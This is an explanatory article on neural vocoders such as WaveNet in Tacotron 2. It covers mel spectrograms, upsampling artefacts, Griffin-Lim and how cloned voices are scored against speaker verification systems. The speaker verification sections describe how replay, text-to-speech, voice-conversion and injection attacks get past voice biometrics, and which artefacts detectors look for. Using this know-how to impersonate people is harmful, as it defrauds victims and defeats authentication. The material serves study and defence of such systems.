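# Neural vocoders and WaveNet-based speech synthesis in voice spoofing

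## Spectrograms, vocoders and speaker verification

A neural vocoder is a neural network that turns a compact description of speech into an audible waveform. Many speech synthesisers end with one, and so do many systems for faking a particular person's voice. These systems start from written text in text-to-speech (TTS), or from a recording of somebody else talking in voice conversion (VC). A first network turns that input into a mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing how much energy the speech has in each frequency band over time. The vocoder then turns the spectrogram into a waveform. The best-known vocoder builds on WaveNet, a network that the AI company DeepMind published in 2016 and that generates audio one sample at a time. The target is either a person, who hears a familiar voice on the phone, or an automatic speaker verification (ASV) system, which is software that checks from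 speech whether a caller is who they claim to be. The fake succeeds if the person or the software accepts it as the real speaker.

### How a recording becomes a mel spectrogram

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, and a computer stores the strength of that signal thousands of times a second. Each stored value is a sample. A recording can only capture frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so 16,000 samples a second captures sound up to 8,000 Hz, and 24,000 captures up to 12,000 Hz. Research on fake voices mostly uses one of these two rates, usually with 16 bits per sample, which allows 65,536 levels.

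Raw audio samples are hard for a network to predict directly from text, because a single vowel can take a couple of thousand of them. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) used a mel spectrogram as an intermediate step in *Natural TTS Synthesis By Conditioning WaveNet On Mel Spectrogram Predictions*. Their system, Google's Tacotron 2, has one network that predicts the spectrogram from text and a WaveNet vocoder that turns it into sound. A mel spectrogram is smoother than a waveform and so easier to predict. It can also be computed from an ordinary recording, which let them train the two networks separately.

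1. Cut the recording into short overlapping pieces, or frames. Each frame lasts 50 milliseconds (1,200 samples at 24,000 a second) and starts 12.5 milliseconds (300 samples) after the one before it, so any given instant falls inside four frames. Fade each frame in and out with a smooth curve, the Hann window, because hard edges would add frequencies that are not in the speech.
2. Take the Fourier transform of each frame. This expresses the frame as a sum of sine waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts). Keep the magnitudes and drop the phases. In Tacotron 2 this leaves 1,025 magnitudes per frame, about 12 Hz apart.
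3. Merge the magnitudes into 80 bands between 125 Hz and 7.6 kHz, each band being a weighted sum of neighbouring magnitudes. The bands follow the mel scale, on which steps of equal size sound to listeners like roughly equal steps in pitch. A common formula for converting *f* hertz into *m* mels is *m* = 2595 log₁₀(1 + *f*/700). By that formula neighbouring bands sit about 24 Hz apart at the bottom of the range and about 230 Hz apart at the top.
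4. Raise any value below 0.01 to 0.01, then take the logarithm, which shrinks the gap between loud and quiet sounds.

One second of speech therefore becomes 1,000 / 12.5 = 80 frames of 80 numbers each, or 6,400 numbers in place of 24,000 samples. The uneven bands give more detail to the low frequencies, which carry much of what makes words intelligible, than to the high ones, which are mostly the hiss of sounds like "s" and "f" and need less precision. When Shen and colleagues tried a step of 5 milliseconds between frames, which gives 200 frames a second, their system mispronounced noticeably more words.

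### What a vocoder has to fill in

A mel spectrogram is a lossy summary, and it is possible to be fairly exact about the loss. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition*, write the computation as

X = log(A|S|)

Here S is the Fourier transform of every frame, |S| keeps only the magnitudes, and A is the table of band weights, which for Tacotron 2 has 80 rows and 1,025 columns. The logarithm loses little information, since exponentiation undoes it. Most of the loss comes from A. If a band adds two neighbouring magnitudes with equal weight, magnitudes of 3 and 1 give the same sum as 2 and 2, and the spectrogram doesn't distinguish the two cases.

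In general the magnitudes split into two parts:

|S| = A†A|S| + (I − A†A)|S|

A† is the pseudo-inverse of A, the closest equivalent to an inverse for a non-square matrix, and I is the identity matrix. Anyone who has the mel spectrogram can compute A†A|S| exactly. Multiplying the remainder, (I − A†A)|S|, by A gives zero, so the spectrogram contains no information about it. With 1,025 magnitudes and only 80 bands, the remainder can vary in at least 945 independent directions in every frame, though many combinations are impossible because they would require negative magnitudes. Tacotron 2's bands also stop at 7.6 kHz, so the spectrogram contains no information about frequencies from there up to 12 kHz.

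Dropping the phases also loses information, though less than one might expect. In *STFT Phase Retrieval*, Jaganathan, Eldar and Hassibi (2015) give the example of the signals (1, 2, 3) and (1, −2, −3). If the frames do not overlap and the cut falls after the first sample, both signals have identical magnitudes, because flipping the sign of a whole frame changes only its phases. They proved that when neighbouring frames overlap, and under mild conditions on the window, the magnitudes determine almost every signal with no zero samples up to one overall phase. For such an audio recording, the remaining ambiguity is between the waveform and its upside-down copy, which sound the same. The result is less surprising given that one second of Tacotron 2's full spectrogram has 80 × 1,025 = 82,000 magnitudes to determine 24,000 samples. The mel version has only 6,400, so the claim that many waveforms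 fit one mel spectrogram rests mainly on the merging of bands.

Finding the waveform that matches a magnitude spectrogram is harder than proving that it exists. The classic method, the Griffin-Lim algorithm of 1984, starts with random phases and builds a waveform. It then computes that waveform's spectrogram, keeps the new phases, restores the known magnitudes and repeats. According to *From Spikes to Speech* (2025), this works because overlapping frames share information, so the phases of one frame constrain those of the next. The algorithm needs no training, but it leaves audible artefacts.

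Another older family of vocoders, including STRAIGHT and WORLD, uses hand-designed measurements of pitch and vocal tract resonances, and the resulting speech often buzzes. A neural vocoder is trained on real recordings paired with their spectrograms. It learns what the detail missing from a spectrogram is usually like, and generates one plausible waveform out of the many that fit. Spoof detectors, the classifiers that separate synthetic speech from genuine speech, check this added detail for signs of synthesis.

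### Mean opinion scores

Researchers measure how good synthesized speech sounds with a mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. In *BnTTS* (2025), as in most such tests, the five ratings are "Bad", "Poor", "Fair", "Good" and "Excellent". The method comes from telephone engineering, and the standard is still *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

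For Tacotron 2, Shen and colleagues had at least eight paid raters score each of 100 test sentences in half-point steps. The synthetic speech scored 4.53 and professional recordings of the same speaker scored 4.58, a gap within the margin of error. A WaveNet vocoder scored 4.51 when working from the full 1,025-value frames and 4.53 when working from 80 mel bands, so the detail lost in the mel spectrogram did not lower the ratings. Griffin-Lim, working from the full frames, scored 3.94.

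Listeners can still hear a difference between synthetic and real speech when their MOS are nearly equal. When the raters compared the two versions side by side on a scale from −3 to 3, they preferred the real one by 0.27 on average, a small but statistically significant margin. In their comments, they attributed this preference mainly to occasional mispronunciations.

Scores from different tests are also not directly comparable. The smallest full-band vocoder in *EffVOC* (2026) scored 4.11, less than 0.05 behind real speech, so real speech scored below 4.16 with those listeners, against 4.58 in Google's test. These scores don't show which vocoder is better. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) studied one cause of such differences in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. Listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear, so if every sample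 in a test is good, the slightly worse ones get low marks. A MOS for naturalness also does not measure whether a voice resembles a given person, so researchers have to ask about that separately.

### How a system verifies a speaker

To enrol in a speaker verification system, the real customer speaks a few sentences. A neural network turns each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that represents who is talking. The system usually averages these lists and stores the result. For the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for testing defences against fake voices, Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) averaged 11 recordings for each woman and 19 for each man.

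The network learns to tell voices apart by training on many of them. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *To what extent can ASV systems naturally defend against spoofing attacks?*, trained most of the systems they tested on 1.2 million recordings of about 7,300 people. Most of their neural systems also read mel spectrograms, again with 80 bands but with 25-millisecond frames every 10 milliseconds, and output an embedding of 192 numbers. The mel input should help an attacker, because it contains no phases and little fine frequency detail. A vocoder's mistakes in either should therefore have only a small effect on the embedding.

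When somebody later claims to be the customer, the system computes an embedding from the new speech and compares it with the stored one. The simplest comparison is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

score = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If embeddings had just two numbers and the enrolled voice's were (3, 4), new speech with the embedding (4, 3) would have a cosine score of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. New speech with the embedding (4, −3) would score (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. Some systems, including the 2019 ASVspoof verifier, use a statistical model instead of the cosine. Either way, the system accepts the claim if the score is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise.

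A speaker verification system can falsely accept an impostor or falsely reject the real customer. Raising the threshold makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common. Operators usually prefer a high threshold, because a wrongly rejected customer can try again or log in another way. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for online log-ins, require a false acceptance rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for the biometrics they permit, which do not include voice.

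To compare systems whatever their thresholds, researchers quote the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. Here are thirty invented scores:

- **The real customer:** 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.75, 0.71, 0.66, 0.62, 0.55, 0.41
- **Other people, in their own voices:** 0.58, 0.47, 0.39, 0.33, 0.28, 0.24, 0.19, 0.15, 0.09, 0.02
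- **Clones of the customer:** 0.87, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.68, 0.64, 0.57, 0.52, 0.45, 0.36

| Threshold | Real customer rejected | Other people accepted | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the system's false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 10%, so its EER is 10%. In real data the two rates seldom match exactly, so the usual method, as in *Enkidu* (2025), is to go through the scores in order and choose the threshold where the rates are closest.

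To measure how well a system rejects clones, Jung and colleagues replace the ordinary impostors with spoofed speech and compute the EER again. In the example, this gives an EER of 40% at a threshold of 0.70. But an operator who set the threshold using ordinary impostors would have it at 0.50, where the system accepts eight clones in ten. Whenever clones are harder to reject than ordinary impostors, the share accepted at the ordinary EER threshold is at least as large as the EER for clones, and it can be much larger. The EER for clones can even exceed 50% when the fakes score higher than the real person does, as Wang and colleagues found with several attacks.

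Speaker verification has become very accurate against ordinary impostors. A standard test is VoxCeleb1, which has more than 100,000 YouTube clips of 1,251 celebrities. On its original trial list, *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports an EER of 8.8% for the older i-vector method and 0.8% for ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used neural network. Li, Cheng and Li (2025) reached 0.12% in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*. The same approach had an EER of 4.67% on CN-Celeb, a different collection, so a low EER on one dataset does not automatically carry over to another. An EER of 0.12% still means 12 false acceptances in 10,000 impostor attempts at that threshold, and none of these tests included cloned voices.

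### Types of spoofing attack

Wang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attack. In impersonation, a human mimic copies the target's voice, and it is unclear how well this works against speaker verification software. In a replay attack, the attacker plays back a recording of the target, usually made in secret. This takes no expertise and can be highly effective, since the speech is genuine. Text-to-speech (TTS) produces the target's voice from text, and voice conversion (VC) changes another person's speech to sound like the target. Attackers can also combine TTS and VC, as did three of the 17 systems that produced fake speech for the 2019 dataset.

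The speech a verification system requires affects which attack is practical. Some systems require a fixed phrase, and a single good recording of that phrase may be enough to attack them. Others accept whatever a caller says to a voice assistant or a call centre agent. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) describes this as the most general form of the task. TTS and VC can produce any sentence, including the answer to an unexpected question, which a recording cannot provide.

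How the audio reaches the system also matters. Logical access covers remote services such as telephone banking, where the user chooses the microphone. An attacker can feed a sound file straight into the phone line or app, with no loudspeaker or room in between. NIST's guidelines call bypassing the sensor in this way an "injection attack" and recommend that the system check what device the sample comes from. In physical access, the operator controls the microphone, such as one on a warehouse door, and the attacker has to play the fake to it through the air.

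The 2015 ASVspoof challenge covered TTS and VC, the 2017 one covered replay, and the 2019 one covered all three, with the TTS and VC attacks under logical access and the replays under physical access. The organisers chose that pairing, but an attacker could also play a clone through a loudspeaker. For physical access they simulated replays in 27 acoustic environments, with three recording distances and three grades of loudspeaker. The verifier did worst when the attacker had recorded from within half a metre and played the recording through a perfect loudspeaker. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which draws on many more speakers in more varied recording conditions and adds adversarial attacks, in which the attacker alters the fake specifically to mislead the system under test.

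## Upsampling a mel spectrogram to the audio rate

Tacotron 2's mel spectrogram has 80 frames per second of speech, while its WaveNet vocoder produces 24,000 audio samples per second, so each frame covers 300 samples. WaveNet requires spectrogram values as an extra input, called conditioning, for every sample. A separate part of the vocoder therefore upsamples the frames, stretching the sequence to the audio rate.

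In *WaveNet*, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016) did the upsampling with a small network of learned transposed convolutions and fed its output into the gated units in the main network. Pons, Pascual and colleagues (2020) reviewed the speech literature in *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* and found that most systems also used transposed convolutions.

### Transposed convolution

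An ordinary convolution slides a short list of weights, the filter, along a signal and outputs a weighted sum at each position. If it moves several places at a time, the output is shorter than the input. A transposed convolution makes the signal longer. It multiplies the filter by the first input value and writes the result into the output. It then moves along the output by a fixed number of places, the stride, and does the same with the next input value. Where the scaled copies of the filter overlap, it adds them.

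For N input values, a stride of s and a filter of length k, the output length is

L = (N − 1)s + k

because the last copy starts (N − 1)s places after the first and is k long. The name comes from matrix algebra. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) writes an ordinary convolution as multiplication by a matrix, and swapping that matrix's rows and columns gives the stretching version. Some papers call it "deconvolution", which the guide advises against, since the operation restores the length of the original signal but not its values.

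If the filter length equals the stride, the copies sit end to end and the output has Ns values. A longer filter adds k − s extra values, which the designer can trim from the ends.

Shen and colleagues used two upsampling layers in Tacotron 2, one fewer than the earlier WaveNet vocoder they modified. The two strides have to multiply to 300. Shen and colleagues do not say which strides they chose, but 15 and 20 would work: the first layer would turn 80 frames into 1,200, and the second would turn those into 24,000. A single layer with a stride of 300 would need a filter at least 300 weights long to leave no gaps, while filters of length 15 and 20 have 35 weights in total. Each layer has one such filter for every pairing of an input band with an output channel, so two layers need far fewer weights overall.

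### Uneven overlap

Take three input values, all equal to 1, a filter of three 1s and a stride of 2. The formula gives an output of (3 − 1) × 2 + 3 = 7 values:

| Output position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| From input 2 | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| From input 3 | | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The input was constant, but the output alternates between 1 and 2 because two copies overlap at positions 3 and 5 and only one copy reaches position 4. A longer input would extend the alternation. With a filter of four 1s, the output is 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, which is level except at the ends. The uneven case, which Pons and colleagues call partial overlap, arises whenever the filter length is not a multiple of the stride.

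A suitable filter length alone does not make the output constant, because the weights of a trained filter are not all 1. The filter 1, 2, 3, 4 with a stride of 2 turns the same input into 1, 2, 4, 6, 4, 6, 3, 4. Away from the ends, the odd positions receive 1 + 3 = 4 and the even ones 2 + 4 = 6. Liu and Liu (2026) give the general rule in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*. For a stride of s, the weights form s groups, each starting at one of the first s weights and taking every s-th weight from there. A constant input gives a constant output only if all the groups have the same sum.

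The rule also means that training could correct the unevenness caused by partial overlap. With a stride of 2, the filter 1, 2, 1 has sums of 1 + 1 and 2, which are equal, so the output is level. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, studied the same problem in image generators, where it produces a visible checkerboard. They found that networks rarely learned to avoid the pattern completely, and that even networks with a suitable filter length often learned weights that produced it.

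### Tones and spectral copies

A pattern that repeats every s output values repeats once for each input value, so if the layer receives f values a second, the pattern is a tone at f hertz, usually with further tones at multiples of f. With strides of 15 and 20, the first layer could add tones at multiples of 80 Hz and the second at multiples of 1,200 Hz.

The checkerboard pattern matters more in audio than in images. *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (2018), which introduced an early audio generator called WaveGAN, compares it to an intrusive texture in images and an "abrasive tone" in audio. The researchers set the network's weights at random 1,000 times, fed in a single pulse each time and averaged the responses. The average had sharp peaks at multiples of the layers' sample rates, including 250 Hz, 1 kHz and 4 kHz. Real recordings also contain those frequencies, so training the generator against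 a classifier that distinguishes real from generated audio may not remove the tones.

Uneven filters are one cause of unwanted tones, and inserting zeros is another. A transposed convolution with stride s gives the same result as inserting s − 1 zeros between neighbouring inputs and then applying an ordinary convolution. With a stride of 2, inserting zeros turns a constant input of 1s into 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. That sequence is the sum of a constant ½ and an alternation of ½, −½, ½, −½, which is a tone that was not in the input. More generally, inserting zeros copies the whole spectrum to higher frequencies. A component at 30 Hz in a signal with 80 values a second reappears at 50 Hz, 110 Hz, 130 Hz and so on, up to half the new rate.

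Signal processing engineers use a low-pass filter, which passes only the original low frequencies, to remove the spectral copies that upsampling creates. A learned filter could also do this, but isn't guaranteed to. *Avocodo* (2022) found that speech from fast vocoders had low frequencies mirrored into the upper part of the spectrum, distorting it.

The strongest copies often come from a constant offset. Many layers add a constant, called a bias, or replace negative values with zero, and both shift the average away from zero. Each later upsampling layer copies this offset to multiples of its input rate. When Pons and colleagues removed the biases and the first layer's zero-clipping from Demucs, a network that splits songs into instruments, the untrained network's tones became much weaker. In a follow-up, *Upsampling layers for music source separation*, Pons, Serrà and colleagues (2021) concluded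 that copied offsets can produce stronger tones than the transposed convolution itself.

The positions of these peaks depend on the strides. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025) derives them mathematically and tests the result on DAC, a network that compresses and rebuilds audio. The researchers trained DAC four times, using three music collections and two random starting points for one of them. The peaks differed slightly in height but appeared at the same frequencies. Encodec, a similar network with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, can have up to 161 peaks. Some spoof detectors use these peaks as evidence of synthesis.

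In all these systems, the upsampling layers help produce the waveform itself. Tacotron 2 uses them only to prepare the conditioning signal for WaveNet, which generates the audio. An uneven conditioning signal could still affect the sound, but WaveNet's layers can compensate for it. The measurements are therefore weaker evidence about WaveNet vocoders than about the faster vocoders that came later.

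### What training repairs

Pons and colleagues retrained Demucs with different upsampling layers and scored each version by its signal-to-distortion ratio, which measures in decibels how close the separated instruments are to the originals. Transposed convolution scored 5.35 dB. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which repeats each value, scored 5.17 dB, and linear interpolation, which draws straight lines between values, scored 4.62 dB. The version without the biases and first-layer clipping scored 5.37 dB, close to the original model's score, so training had largely corrected the problems present at the start.

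In informal listening, tones were still audible after training, especially in silent passages and with kinds of sound absent from the training data. The interpolating versions did not have this problem. A vocoder might produce similar tones with an unfamiliar voice, although these tests used music, not speech. *dCoNNear* (2025) offers some support, reporting that a neural model of the inner ear, given a pure 1 kHz tone, produced extra peaks with every upsampling method tried, and that the artefacts remained after training.

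The decibel scores may also favour the wrong method. In a small test in the 2021 study, ten expert listeners rated the separation of four songs. Pons and colleagues concluded that the faults of interpolation were less objectionable than tones, even though interpolation scored lower.

### Repeating and interpolating frames

The simplest alternative to a transposed convolution is to repeat each frame 300 times. Van den Oord and colleagues tried repetition in the original WaveNet and found that it "worked slightly worse", but gave no figure.

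Repeating frames turns a smooth curve into a staircase. At 80 frames per second, if the energy in one band rises and falls 30 times a second, repetition keeps 78% of the size of that ripple but adds a false ripple at 50 Hz with 47% of the original size. Linear interpolation reduces the false ripple to 22% of the original size, but keeps only 61% of the real one. Both methods leave a constant input constant, so neither adds a tone to it.

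Odena, Dumoulin and Olah recommended interpolating first and then applying an ordinary convolution, whose learned weights can restore some of what interpolation removed. They got their best results with nearest-neighbour interpolation and had difficulty getting bilinear interpolation, the two-dimensional version of linear interpolation, to work. This method is slower than transposed convolution because its convolution runs over the longer signal. In the Demucs tests, one pass through the training data took 423 seconds with nearest-neighbour interpolation and 319 seconds with transposed convolution.

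According to *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025), interpolation lowers quality because it does not remove the mirrored copies properly and weakens frequencies that should stay. *FA-GAN* (2024) keeps the transposed convolution and runs a second one beside it to calculate the overlap at each position, then divides the first output by the second. In the example with the filter of three 1s, this turns 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 into seven 1s. *Avocodo* leaves the upsampling layers unchanged and trains the vocoder with new classifiers and error measures that penalise the artefacts.

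### The Griffin-Lim algorithm

Griffin-Lim converts frames to samples without learned upsampling, starting from all 1,025 magnitudes per frame. If the phases were also known, an inverse Fourier transform would turn each frame into 1,200 samples, and adding these pieces 300 samples apart would give the waveform. This is equivalent to a transposed convolution with a stride of 300 and a filter length of 1,200, except that the filters are fixed sine waves. The overlap is even because the filter length is a multiple of the stride and the overlapping Hann windows add up to a constant.

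The missing phases are the difficulty. Write M for the known magnitudes, φ for the current guess at the phases, STFT for the Fourier transform of all the frames, and iSTFT for the inverse with its overlapping and adding. The loop of guessing phases and restoring magnitudes is then a single repeated update:

φ ← phase of STFT(iSTFT(M·e^(iφ)))

Because the starting phases are random, neighbouring frames have different values for the samples they share. Adding the frames together averages out some of these differences, and the phases of the averaged waveform are more consistent than the old ones. The mismatch between the waveform's magnitudes and M never grows between rounds, but it can stop shrinking before it reaches zero.

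A very small example can get stuck in this way. Suppose the signal 1, 2, 3 is cut into the frames (1, 2) and (2, 3), without a window. The Fourier transform of a two-sample frame is the sum and difference of its samples, here 3 and −1, then 5 and −1. The magnitudes are 3, 1, 5 and 1, and each phase is a plus or minus sign. If the first guess has only the sign of the first difference wrong, the first frame becomes (2, 1) and the second stays (2, 3). Averaging the two values for the shared middle sample gives 2, 1.5, 3. The sums and differences of that signal are 3.5, 0.5, 4.5 and −1.5, which have the same signs as the guess, so every further round returns the same wrong signal.

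Real frames are longer and overlap more, which gives the algorithm more information, but it can still converge to a wrong answer. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm*, a chapter of an online speech processing textbook, runs it on two pure tones. The algorithm recovers the higher tone decently but gets stuck on the lower one. After 32 rounds on recorded speech, the overall quality is good, but the distortion is fairly easy to hear.

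### Griffin-Lim against WaveNet in Tacotron 2

In the listening tests of Tacotron 2, Griffin-Lim scored well below WaveNet. For that comparison Shen and colleagues trained the first network to predict 1,025 values per frame and passed the result to each vocoder in turn. These are the exact scores with their 95% confidence intervals, and the last row is the normal system:

| Vocoder | Input per frame | MOS |
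|---|---|---|
| Griffin-Lim | 1,025 magnitudes | 3.944 ± 0.091 |
| WaveNet | 1,025 magnitudes | 4.510 ± 0.054 |
| WaveNet | 80 mel bands | 4.526 ± 0.066 |

Changing the vocoder raised the score by 0.566. The older Google system that the new one was meant to replace, which joined snippets of recorded speech, scored 4.166. The new system scored below that with one vocoder and above it with the other.

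The test favours WaveNet in that Google trained it on 24.6 hours of speech from a single professional speaker, the same one the raters heard. Griffin-Lim works the same way for every voice, so the gap might be smaller for a speaker with little WaveNet training data.

Training also lets WaveNet adapt to the faults of the network before it, which predicts spectrograms that are smoother and less detailed than real ones. When given predicted mel spectrograms, a WaveNet trained on predicted ones scored 4.526, while one trained on spectrograms of real recordings scored 4.362. Griffin-Lim cannot restore the lost detail because it only searches for a waveform that matches the magnitudes it receives.

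## How WaveNet generates a waveform

WaveNet generates a waveform one sample at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible value of the next sample, draws one value at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the audio produced so far. In Tacotron 2, it does this 24,000 times for each second of speech, with the upsampled mel spectrogram as an extra input each time.

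### A probability for every sample

Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the samples of a waveform and c for the spectrogram. The probability of the whole waveform is a product with one factor per sample, where the vertical bar means "given":

p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

Suppose a recording has three samples, and a network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, computing each from the samples before it. The probability of the whole recording is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize this probability for real recordings.

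The equation holds for any set of probabilities, so splitting the waveform this way loses nothing, and each factor covers only one sample. Tsiaras (2023), in *An implementation of WaveNet*, a lecture at the University of Crete, explains that this matters because counting how often each combination occurs in recorded speech works only for one or two samples. With 256 possible levels per sample, three samples already have 16.8 million combinations, and most never appear in any dataset. WaveNet replaces the counting with a neural network that computes each factor. Models that predict each value from the ones before it are called autoregressive.

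### Causal and dilated convolutions

WaveNet's layers are causal convolutions, which use only present and past values. An ordinary convolution centred on one sample would also use the samples after it, so in training the network could copy the sample it was supposed to predict.

Plain causal convolutions need many layers to cover a long stretch of audio. With a filter of length 2, each layer adds one sample to the receptive field, the span of past samples that can affect a prediction. Four layers therefore cover five samples, and covering a quarter of a second at 24,000 samples a second would take about 6,000 layers.

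A dilated convolution covers more by skipping values. With filter length 2 and dilation 8, a layer combines the current value with the one eight steps earlier. Take four layers with dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The top layer combines two outputs of the layer below that are eight steps apart, each of those combines two outputs four steps apart, and so on down. Together they reach 16 consecutive samples. For filter length k the receptive field is

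R = 1 + (k − 1) × (sum of all the dilations)

WaveNet doubles the dilation at every layer from 1 to 512, then starts again at 1. The ten dilations in one cycle add up to 1,023, so with a filter length of 2, one cycle covers 1,024 samples. Three cycles cover 3,070, the figure that *Quasi-Periodic WaveNet Vocoder* (2019) gives for a standard network. Repeating the cycle also adds layers, which lets the network compute more complicated functions of the same samples.

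Tacotron 2's vocoder has 30 layers in three cycles. Shen and colleagues report a receptive field of 6,139 samples, or about 256 milliseconds. They do not give the filter length, but it must be 3, because 1 + 2 × 3 × 1,023 = 6,139. Van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017) made the same change from length 2 to length 3 in *Parallel WaveNet*, because they had raised the sampling rate from 16,000 to 24,000 Hz and needed a wider receptive field.

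### The gated unit and its conditioning

Each layer runs two dilated convolutions on its input x and multiplies the results. With both kinds of conditioning included, the calculation is

z = tanh(W₁∗x + V₁∗y + U₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂∗x + V₂∗y + U₂h)

The asterisk stands for convolution, ⊙ for multiplying matching entries, and W, V and U for learned weights. The tanh function maps any number into the range −1 to 1, and the sigmoid σ maps it into 0 to 1. The sigmoid output controls how much of the tanh output gets through. In their first experiments, van den Oord and colleagues found that this gating worked significantly better for audio than the more common choice of replacing negative values with zero.

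The term y is the local conditioning, which changes over time. In Tacotron 2 it is the upsampled mel spectrogram. The term h is the global conditioning, a list of numbers that stays the same for the whole recording, such as a code for the speaker.

Suppose at some instant the past audio contributes 0.5 to the tanh half and 2 to the gate, and the spectrogram contributes nothing. The output is tanh(0.5) × σ(2) = 0.46 × 0.88 = 0.41. If the spectrogram instead adds −4 to the gate, the output becomes 0.46 × σ(−2) = 0.46 × 0.12 = 0.055. The spectrogram has almost shut this unit off, although the past audio is unchanged. Each layer has a few hundred such units, and the spectrogram can influence them in all 30 layers.

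### Residual and skip connections

A layer's output z goes to two places. One copy passes through a small set of weights, the network adds the result to the layer's input, and the sum goes to the next layer. With this residual connection, the layer only has to compute a correction to its input, and in training the error signal can travel back through the additions to the early layers without fading. According to Tsiaras, WaveNets of more than 30 layers need these connections.

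The other copy goes straight to the end of the network through a skip connection. The network adds up the contributions of all the layers and passes the total through two more small layers to get the output. According to Tsiaras, the original design passes 512 numbers per sample from layer to layer and 256 along each skip connection.

In *Do WaveNets Dream of Acoustic Waves?*, Hua (2018) trained a WaveNet without conditioning on about an hour of speech from each of four speakers, then tested whether a weighted sum of each layer's outputs could recover known properties of the speech. Pitch became much easier to recover at around the seventh layer, roughly where the receptive field reaches 160 samples, or two periods of a typical female voice at 16,000 samples a second. In layers 15 to 17, the correlation between the recovered and true pitch levelled off at about 0.9, although the model was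 trained only to predict the next sample.

Hua also tried to predict the next sample from these weighted sums. The sums from any one layer did about as well as a conventional linear predictor, and those from all the layers together came within 2 decibels of the network's own prediction. The layers evidently hold different information, which supports the use of skip connections. However, the networks were small and had no spectrogram as input. A vocoder gets much of this information from the spectrogram and may compute less of it.

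### Compressing 65,536 levels into 256

Recordings normally have 16 bits per sample, so a network that gave every possible level its own probability would need 65,536 outputs. The original WaveNet reduces the number to 256 with a method from digital telephony called mu-law companding. For a sample x between −1 and 1, it computes

f(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln(256)

and rounds the result to one of 256 evenly spaced levels. A sample at 1% of full scale becomes ln(3.55) / ln(256) = 1.267 / 5.545 = 0.228, so it lands about 23% of the way up the coded range. Plain rounding to 256 equal steps would leave a sound that quiet with about one step on either side of zero, and mu-law gives it about 29. The loud end pays for this. Neighbouring levels are about 0.02% of full scale apart near silence and about 4% apart at the top, where the loud sound helps to hide the error.

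Mu-law coding made little difference to listeners' ratings in the 2016 tests. Real US English recordings scored 4.55 with 16 bits and 4.46 after coding, while Mandarin recordings scored slightly higher after coding.

The network turns its 256 outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each output and divides each result by their total. For example, outputs of 2, 1 and 0 would become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and then probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Van den Oord and colleagues chose softmax because it can represent a distribution of any shape, including one with two separate peaks.

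### The mixture of logistic distributions

A softmax treats the levels as unrelated categories. Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) point out in *PixelCNN++*, a paper on generating images, that nothing in the design makes level 128 similar to levels 127 and 129, so the network has to learn this from data. A level that never occurs in training gets zero probability even if its neighbours are common. Both problems would be far worse with 65,536 levels.

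Their alternative assumes that each stored value is a rounded version of a continuous one. The continuous value follows a mixture of logistic distributions, which are bell-shaped curves much like the normal distribution. The probability of level x is the area under the mixture between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5:

P(x) = Σ πᵢ [σ((x + 0.5 − μᵢ)/sᵢ) − σ((x − 0.5 − μᵢ)/sᵢ)]

Each curve in the sum has a weight πᵢ, a centre μᵢ and a width sᵢ. For example, a curve with its centre at level 100 and a width of 2 assigns a probability of 12.4% to level 100, 11.7% to level 101 and 0.3% to level 110, so neighbouring levels automatically have similar probabilities.

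Shen and colleagues use a mixture of ten logistic distributions in Tacotron 2. The network outputs 30 numbers per sample and generates 16-bit audio without mu-law companding.

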